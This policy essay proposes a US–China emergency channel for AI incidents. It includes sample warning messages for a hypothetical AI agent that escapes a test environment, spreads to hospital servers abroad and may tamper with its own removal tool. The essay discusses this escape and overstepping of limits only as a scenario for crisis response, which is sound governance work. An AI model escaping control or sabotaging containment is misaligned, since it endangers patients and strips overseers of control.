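Suppose the agent escapes at 06:40 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and reaches the hospitals' servers at about 07:30. The company notices at 08:05 and calls its government at 08:30. The duty officer there sends the first notice at 08:50, while the hospitals' government is still trying to trace the traffic to its source. The table gives the sender's three messages.

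| Field | First notice, 08:50 | Update, 10:50 | Closure, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | An AI agent left a company's test environment at about 06:40. The company noticed at 08:05. | No change. | The agent was active outside the company from 06:40 to 13:15. |
| Affected systems | About 40 servers abroad, 6 of them in your country. One appears to belong to a hospital network. List attached. | 52 servers abroad, 11 of them in your country. Our first figure was too low. New list attached. | 52 servers abroad, 11 of them in your country. We have found no others. |
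| Confidence | High that the agent belongs to this company. Low on the number of servers. | High for 9 of your 11 servers, which an internet provider's records confirm. Low for the other 2, which we know only from the agent's own logs. | High that the agent has stopped on every listed server. Moderate that no copy survives elsewhere. |
| Containment steps | The company cancelled the agent's passwords at 08:20. The agent is still running. | The agent has stopped on 47 servers. It is still running on 5, including 2 in your country. | The last known copy stopped at 13:15. |
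| Help requested | Disconnect the listed machines but do not erase them. Tell us about any we have missed. | Block the attached addresses. Tell us whether the traffic has stopped. | Keep your logs for a joint review. |
| Next update | By 11:00, even if we have nothing new. | By 14:00. | None, unless either side reopens the case. |

The hospital's government acknowledges the first notice eight minutes after it arrives:

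> We received your first notice at 08:50. Our response team has the list. We take no position on the cause in this reply. Does the agent change or delete records on the machines it enters? We will write again by 09:45.

Sending the acknowledgement does not mean accepting the sender's explanation, so the duty officer can send it without a political decision. The question it contains is urgent because doctors may be relying on those records to check a patient's allergies or last dose. The company's engineers might answer the question directly, with a government official on the line.

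In the first notice, the sender states where the agent came from but leaves the assurance that the intrusion was an accident to a diplomat, who might call at 09:30. The sender also admits what it doesn't know. When the number of affected machines rises from 6 to 11, the receiver already knows that the first figure was uncertain and has less reason to suspect concealment.

Including a time for the next update also helps. An officer who expects a message at 11:00 doesn't have to interpret the silence at 10:15. If the sender has learned nothing new by 11:00, it should still write to say so, because a missed deadline would cause the worry the deadline was meant to prevent.

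Both governments should have to agree before the case is closed. The hospital's defenders should check their own traffic before reconnecting anything, and either government should be able to reopen the case if the agent reappears.

For the form, Elmgren and Koh point to existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and CSET's classification of AI harms. These are good sources of shared definitions, but they were not designed for sending a warning at night. The OECD's framework has 29 items, of which only seven are mandatory. An officer can fill in six fields in ten minutes and leave the rest for the review.

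### What to leave out

The sample messages don't name the company or the model or explain how the agent works, because the hospitals don't need that information to disconnect a server. A government can usually separate what the receiver needs to know in order to act from what would only satisfy the receiver's curiosity.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) draws a similar line for talks about testing. He thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in areas such as biology, where it could help someone do harm. He recommends that American officials work closely with developers to avoid revealing secrets by accident. There would be little time for that during an emergency,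 so each company should agree beforehand which fields of the message its government may pass on.

The software flaw that let the agent in is a harder case. Naming it would help the hospitals and make the warning more convincing, but the receiver could use the flaw to break into other networks until the software's maker fixes it. Both governments keep some flaws secret for use in their own operations. Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers think the security services see those reports. The sender could first describe a defence, such as switching off a particular service, and name the flaw once a fix is available. If no such defence exists and patients are at risk, the sender should probably name the flaw anyway.

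Intelligence sources need similar care. Suppose American officials learn from an intercepted call that a Chinese laboratory has lost control of an AI agent. They can ask Beijing about traffic from certain internet addresses, which anyone watching the network could have seen, without mentioning the call. If only the interception revealed the problem, even a vague question could expose the source. Intelligence officials would then have to weigh the risk of losing the source against the damage the agent might do, and the duty officer should not make that choice alone.

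The hospital's government has secrets too, but it doesn't have to send patients' records or a full map of the network to confirm that the agent reached a server. The sender should also state in each message how far the receiver may pass it on. Cyber response teams already use a colour scheme for this, from red for the named recipients only to clear for anyone. Marking a list of infected machines red would make it useless to the hospitals, because the duty officer couldn't show it to them.

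Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that cooperation must rest on reciprocity, including in reports of safety incidents and methods for evaluating models, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. For a warning, reciprocity could mean only that both governments fill in the same fields. If each waited for the other to reveal an equally sensitive fact, the exchange would stall at the start.

### Forged messages

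A criminal or a third government could send a false warning to start a quarrel or persuade defenders to switch off a system that is working normally. AI has made voices and video poor evidence of identity. In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable.

Digital signatures are a much stronger check. Each office creates a pair of long numbers called keys. It keeps one secret on a device that stays off the internet and gives the other to its counterpart in person, much as embassies delivered the coded tapes for the 1963 hotline. To send a warning, the officer uses the secret key to compute a code from the text, and the receiver tests the code with the matching key. The test fails if a forger wrote the message or if someone changed "11 servers" to "10" in transit. Each message also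 needs a number and a time, so that nobody can record a genuine warning and pass it off as new a month later.

A signature shows only that someone used the office's secret key. The device holding the key could be stolen, and a message that does come from the office can still be false. For an urgent request, the receiver should also call the sender on a number it already has, never on one given in the message. It should do the same when a warning arrives without a valid signature. Many such messages will be hoaxes, but one might come from an official whose equipment has failed.

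The receiver should not run any program that arrives with a warning, even a signed one. In the hospital case, the company may send its government a tool for removing the agent, unaware that the agent has altered it. A plain list of addresses is much safer.

### Translation and backup links

Each government could write in its own language, as Washington and Moscow did, and attach a rough translation. Fixed fields would remove much of the risk of mistranslation, because an address or a time in UTC reads the same in any language. For the remaining words, the governments would need an agreed glossary. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security", so a message about an AI *anquan* incident might describe an accident or an attack.

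Diplomats sometimes benefit from ambiguous wording. Chinese officials translated the "very sorry" in the 2001 Hainan letter in a way that sounded more like an apology, and both governments could accept the result. Technical staff can't work with that ambiguity, which is another reason to keep their messages separate from the diplomats'. Translation software can produce the first draft, but a person should check any sentence about cause or intent.

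The main link may also fail during the incident it is meant to handle, if the agent has disrupted an internet provider or a cloud company. A backup therefore should not share the main link's cables, power supply or cloud service. This is not difficult for two governments with embassies and satellites, which could send text over a satellite circuit, fall back on the telephone, and then have a diplomat deliver a sealed letter by hand.

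CATALINK, a proposed crisis link for leaders of the nuclear-armed states, is a more ambitious design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes its three parts. A leader or official would write a text message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker would choose the message's path, and a permanently active mesh network would carry it over several kinds of radio signal. Each station in a mesh can pass messages to others, so one broken station need not stop delivery. The design uses open-source technology, so each government could inspect it for hidden weaknesses.

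The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) calls for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, in a system that would supplement existing hotlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues that a modern conflict would probably involve more than two nuclear-armed states, whereas each of today's crisis links connects only two. AI incidents can also involve more than two states, since an agent can spread to a dozen countries in a morning.

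CATALINK is still a proposal, although Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the work through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The United States and China should not wait for it. They could borrow its most useful idea now, a text device simple enough for each side's engineers to take apart and check.

### Checks and exercises

A daily automatic test can show that the equipment works, but not whether anyone at the other end can help. Staff should also send a test at an unannounced hour each week, sometimes at 3 a.m. in the receiver's capital, and the receiving officer should have to get a specialist on the phone before replying. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges for the same reason, to keep the channel ready between emergencies.

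Joint exercises can test decisions that a communication check does not. Officials might receive a notice that lists the wrong machines, a forged message that arrives an hour before the real one, or a question that the company's lawyers won't let its engineers answer. Staff could also change shifts partway through the exercise. American and Chinese officials would probably be more open about a hospital in a fictional country than about their own networks. Every message would need the word "exercise" at the top.

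Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) state their main point in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The people who would answer the line should take part in these talks, rather than the senior officials who usually attend bilateral meetings. Companies should join as well, because a duty officer who has never spoken to a laboratory's night engineer may spend the first hour of an emergency looking for the engineer's phone number.

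## How could named contacts grow into a permanent crisis channel?

Named contacts could grow into a permanent crisis channel if each addition gives officials on both sides regular work, so that somebody notices when the channel lapses. In September 2026, Xiao proposed that the two governments begin with "designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies" and develop them into more formal crisis mechanisms as the dialogue matured. She thinks a small start is practical while both governments are still building expertise. Her article does not describe the steps between the two stages.

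### Six stages

The table gives one possible sequence.

| Stage | What it adds | What it requires | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged names | Each government knows whom to call | A decision about which agency answers | Agencies compete for the role, or the named official leaves |
| Routine checks | Evidence that someone answers at any hour | Staff on duty with permission to reply | Staff answer tests but not real questions |
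| Shared vocabulary and message form | Warnings that both sides read the same way | Technical staff and translators | Each side wants its own framework to be the standard |
| Regular reviews and exercises | Practice in making decisions, and a place to correct mistakes | Cases that both sides will discuss, and help from companies | The talks turn to export controls, or one side cancels |
| Written agreement | Duties that outlast the people who negotiated them | Approval from leaders and lawyers | The two sides disagree about scope, or let a renewal date pass |
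| Paired centres | Permanent staff, a budget and an institutional memory | Money, and enough messages to keep the staff busy | Legal disputes delay the opening, or the office has nothing to do |

The first stage takes little effort, but it can stall for domestic reasons. The Asia Society describes several American agencies competing to lead on advanced AI, including the office of the National Cyber Director. A president can name a temporary contact before that competition is settled and tell Beijing when the contact changes.

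Routine tests let a government measure how reliably the line works. If the two offices test it once a week at unannounced hours and all 26 tests in six months succeed, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of such calls would fail. After a year without a failure, the figure falls to about 6%. These figures apply only to calls similar to the tests. Chinese staff on the defence link answered test calls but went quiet when the Americans raised anything sensitive. Some tests should therefore include a question that staff need permission to answer, such as whether an invented server address belongs to a particular company.

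Scholars have already done some of the work on vocabulary. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has held 14 rounds since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Official language also overlaps more than one would expect from the politics. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order on AI that features heavily in their analysis. And even if both governments worry about "reliability", they may disagree about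 whether a particular failure warrants a call.

Governments also need a way to rank incidents. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* argues that how states cooperate on military AI crises will depend on whether they can first agree on a method for setting priorities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, partly meets this need. It grades risks and covers loss of control, and the Asia Society considers it a natural reference document for technical talks. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to adopt the other's framework. They could instead keep their own terms and write a glossary that shows which ones match, with a borderline example for each.

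Xiao has suggested that the two countries run scenario exercises either jointly or in parallel, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Parallel exercises are easier to start because neither government would have to show the other its internal arguments. Each would work through the same fictional accident at home, and the two would then compare how long they took to identify the company and approve a message.

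Exercises can also show what a government should have prepared. An official involved in unofficial US–China talks on AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that people typically assume a military incident is intentional, and that a government can't prove otherwise unless it has already worked on safety standards and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised they would have to go beyond principles and discuss details. This is one side's account of the talks, but the point applies equally to American forces.

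The last stage can fail even after leaders have signed an agreement. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and the centre never opened. Paired national offices avoid most of these problems because each office operates in its own country, under that country's law.

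Staffing is a smaller obstacle. Keeping a desk open around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. Keeping both a duty officer and an AI specialist present at all times would take about ten. Either government could easily afford these staff, but they would be hard to justify for three messages a year. An AI desk inside an existing watch centre would be a sensible first version, since its staff could do other work on quiet nights.

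### When leaders announce the channel first

The stages need not happen in this order. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel before they had publicly named an office or defined an incident. Similarly, they agreed on their defence link in 2008 but did not add the annex on using it in a crisis until 2015.

Starting with leaders helps in China, where staff have been reluctant to speak without approval. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, says that signals from leaders provide "top-cover for practical engagement". The drawback is that leaders get most of the credit on the day of the announcement. Kimmel warns that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as to lengthen a thin list of summit results.

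Leaders can reduce this risk by including deadlines in the announcement. They might give officials 30 days to exchange names, 60 days to make the first test call and six months to hold an exercise. Journalists and legislators can then ask about any deadline that officials miss.

Few of the stages depend strictly on earlier ones, though an exercise needs participants and a message form needs some agreed terms. A written agreement can come at almost any point, but a detailed one would probably benefit from a year of practice. The negotiators would then know whether staff can answer within 15 minutes or whether half an hour is more realistic.

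### Four proposals

Researchers have proposed several parts of a permanent channel separately.

Godek and Elmgren focus on regular meetings. In their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, the two governments would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups on military and civilian AI, which would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce this structure in phases. Godek and Elmgren adapt the format of the two countries' maritime talks, but would have appointed representatives lead the dialogue, as in the earlier Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

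Cabinet-level officials led the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which met from 2009 to 2016 and ended when Trump and Xi replaced it the following year, while the maritime talks, which military officers run, have continued since 1998 despite cancellations. Having career officials lead the subgroups would therefore be safer, because the technical meetings could go on while a new administration chooses its representative. Finding equivalent technical bodies will be harder. CAISI is a government agency, while the China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, and the Asia Society notes that the network itself doesn't test models.

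A dialogue still needs staff who can answer at night, and the AI Risk Reduction Center that Elmgren and Koh suggest, led by the State Department and CAISI, could provide them. They expect the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities, so it could house the centre. They describe the centre only in a footnote, which does not cover its budget or what its staff would do between emergencies. The routine exchanges in Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would fill some of that time.

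Ruhl's AI Incidents Measures Agreement would add obligations for the two governments to report AI incidents and to give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These reports and notices would give a centre regular work.

The notices have become harder to provide since Ruhl wrote in 2024. He compared them to the warnings that AI companies then had to give the American government under Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If an agreement used a similar threshold, Chinese companies short of advanced chips might train a very capable model without reaching it. Washington could then have to announce more than Beijing, and American critics would criticize the imbalance.

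The fourth proposal, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, would adapt the 1972 rules for warships to encounters between autonomous machines. According to Ruhl, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has since developed the idea further in a study financed by a fund he manages. The 1972 rules relied on captains to interpret signals and use their judgement. An autonomous boat will keep its distance only if its designers have programmed it to, and it may fail to recognise a warning that a sailor would understand. A modern agreement would therefore need signals that machines can recognise, and a way to report that a vessel has stopped responding to its operators' commands.

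Such an agreement would cover the stray drone in the South China Sea, but not less visible military uses of AI. Qi Haotian, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that at the strategic level AI is embedded at many points in systems that combine people and machines. Rules for autonomous vessels would not apply if software misled a human officer into giving a bad order.

These proposals mostly complement each other. The US and China could use Godek and Elmgren's dialogue to negotiate Ruhl's notices, send those notices through a centre, and leave encounters between military drones to the maritime talks. Setting up everything at once would be a mistake, because a dispute over training runs could then delay the emergency line.

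### Proposals by Chinese scholars

Chinese scholars have proposed many of the same mechanisms. Their essays show what influential people in Beijing can recommend in public, though they are not statements of government policy.

Besides contact points, Xiao wants the two countries to communicate about unexpected behaviour by advanced models, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and weaknesses in AI systems. She suggests that they identify protected types of infrastructure and consider voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. A duty officer could also use the list of protected infrastructure to decide whether an incident was serious.

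Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. He would also develop it by breaking nuclear systems into steps and identifying the risks in each. Because secrecy and distrust are greatest in military matters, he recommends building on agreed principles there before attempting technical cooperation. His reasoning would support starting the incident channel with civilian systems.

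Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning as part of cooperation limited to high-risk issues. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. American negotiators who arrived with a finished message form could fail for this reason, even if Beijing liked every field in it. They would do better to bring an incomplete draft and ask China for its own.

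The Chinese proposals differ from the American ones mainly in how they connect the channel to the wider relationship. Xiao's wish to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting is reasonable for a scheduled dialogue but would be a bad rule for an emergency line. If a Chinese AI agent escaped the day after Washington tightened chip controls, both countries would still need to talk.

### What should the channel lead to?

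American specialists disagree about what the talks should eventually produce. Chris McGuire has called for agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but thinks the talks could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties.

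Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who quote both men in their Brookings article, think each asks for too much. They want only regular meetings of technical experts, with no bargaining. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is right. Their example is the 2024 nuclear statement. They think the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

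There is a serious argument for McGuire's goal, since a contact point can report that a dangerous model has escaped but can't prevent companies from building one. Limits would also give a centre regular messages to send, but neither government has shown much interest in accepting limits. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire himself said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. He seems to be describing a distant goal more than the next step.

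Triolo's red lines would be more useful to an emergency channel. Each government would know which acts the other would treat as a crisis, and officials could make some of those acts triggers for using the channel. Sun also considers mutually acceptable red lines crucial for AI in nuclear command systems, because he thinks a complete ban there is unrealistic. But to define a red line around cyber operations, both governments would have to discuss what their own hackers do. A published line might also encourage operations just short of it.

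MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange would be the easiest to start. CNAS (2024) also thought that sharing testing and evaluation standards was politically achievable, partly because these affect far more civilian users than soldiers. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) likewise recommends starting with tests for extreme risks, which it compares to crash tests for cars. But participants could compare tests every month and still have no agreed way to reach each other in an emergency. MacCarthy and Schonander address emergencies only briefly, saying the dialogue might include a commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings if something urgent happens.

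Even modest talks may be difficult. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate the chance of productive talks on 12 topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. A survey of 13 people, most of whom Kimmel knew professionally, can't settle the matter, but the difference fits a familiar pattern in which people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from it.

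The two governments don't have to resolve this dispute before they open an emergency line, because all three approaches would benefit from one. But they have to keep the line separate from the larger goals. If Beijing suspected that naming a duty officer was the first step towards limits on its models, it would have a good reason to delay. Washington would give up very little by adding a sentence that says participation creates no obligation to negotiate limits.

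### Adding other countries

Elmgren and Koh would begin with only the United States and China, because they lead in advanced AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. A small group also needs fewer links. Two governments need one, but if every member has to reach every other directly, five need 10 and ten need 45, each with its own keys and tests. A shared network would need less equipment, but all its members would still have to agree on the rules.

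More members would also make governments less candid. An American official might describe a software flaw to one Chinese office if hospitals were at risk. The same official would hesitate if 20 governments could read the message, since any of them might use the flaw or leak it. Senders would probably leave out the details that make a warning believable.

The case for including Russia is strongest for nuclear risks. Sun would encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the United Nations. Trump, Xi and Putin have already promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could cover AI in nuclear command systems. Russia is less central to handling a runaway commercial agent, and Washington could warn Moscow through the two countries' existing risk reduction centres. Adding Russia to the US–China line would bring in a third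 government's disputes for little extra protection.

Allied AI safety institutes employ people who can interpret strange behaviour by a model. Several belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 without China. MacCarthy and Schonander see such networks as a model for expanding the bilateral talks, as long as the result stays "rigidly non-regulatory". But if American allies joined the emergency line as a group, Beijing might think it was dealing with an alliance and ask to bring its own partners. The institutes could more easily join exercises and technical reviews, where a week's delay does no harm.

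Cai argues that AI governance must include the Global South, not just a few technological powers. Sun also denies that he wants a "G2" of China and the United States. They have a point, since other countries will suffer from accidents that begin in American or Chinese laboratories. Australia already has, but it could rely on an ally. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital network in Kenya, the US–China line wouldn't help the Kenyan government.

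As a compromise, each centre could keep separate links with many governments but use the same message form for all of them. The American nuclear centre already exchanges notices with dozens of partners in roughly this way. The sender could then give the affected country a detailed warning and send everyone else a shorter notice. The UN's directory of cyber contacts could help centres reach countries with which they have no link. Washington and Beijing could still communicate quickly and with some candour, but smaller countries would depend on larger ones to judge whether an incident affected them.

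The two governments are also promoting rival institutions. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. If either government tried to put the incident channel inside its own institution, the other would probably refuse to join. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such projects separate from the channel, which seems right.

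### Surviving a change of leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen*. Relying on the two leaders' relationship would weaken an emergency channel, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and relations could sour much sooner. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts also see shifting politics in Washington as a test of the current détente.

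Because the AI dialogue depends on the trade talks, the incident channel should have its own short agreement between the offices that answer it. It could then continue if the trade talks broke down or Bessent left the Treasury.

Career staff help a channel survive an American election. The Asia Society notes that the leadership of American agencies turns over heavily every four years, and it stresses continuity of personnel. In practice, the deputy should stay when the director leaves, and each new director should speak to the Chinese counterpart in the first week. The staff should keep a log of past messages, including the mistakes, so a new officer can see how the other side usually writes.

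Elmgren and Koh want the channel to have formal recognition and provisions for renewal. An agreement that needs periodic renewal can lapse, however. The US–China agreement on science and technology, first signed in 1979, lapsed in August 2024 while the two governments negotiated changes, and they did not renew it until December. Research projects can survive a gap of several months, but an emergency line has to be available at all times. It would be safer for the channel's agreement to continue automatically unless one side gave, say, six months' notice, with a review every two years.

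No clause can force a government to answer after a political rupture, but the two sides could agree in advance that the emergency line and its checks will continue even if they suspend other talks. A leader who wanted to close the line would then have to do so explicitly. Chinese staff would have standing instructions to keep answering, so they would not have to guess whether a suspension of military talks applied to them.

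Keeping the channel technical and little known would help it last, because a government that wants to show anger sends a much weaker signal by suspending such an office than by breaking off prominent talks.

When official contacts fail, unofficial ones can partly replace them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued through Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon crisis. Xiao wants secure online platforms and meetings in third countries, where experts can disagree without worrying that attending will make future travel difficult. Scholars can't give an official warning, but they may be able to explain why officials aren't responding.

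After a break in relations, one government has to call first, and both may worry about looking eager. A fixed schedule makes that first call easier. If a test message is due every Monday, the officer who sends it is following a routine and makes no political concession.
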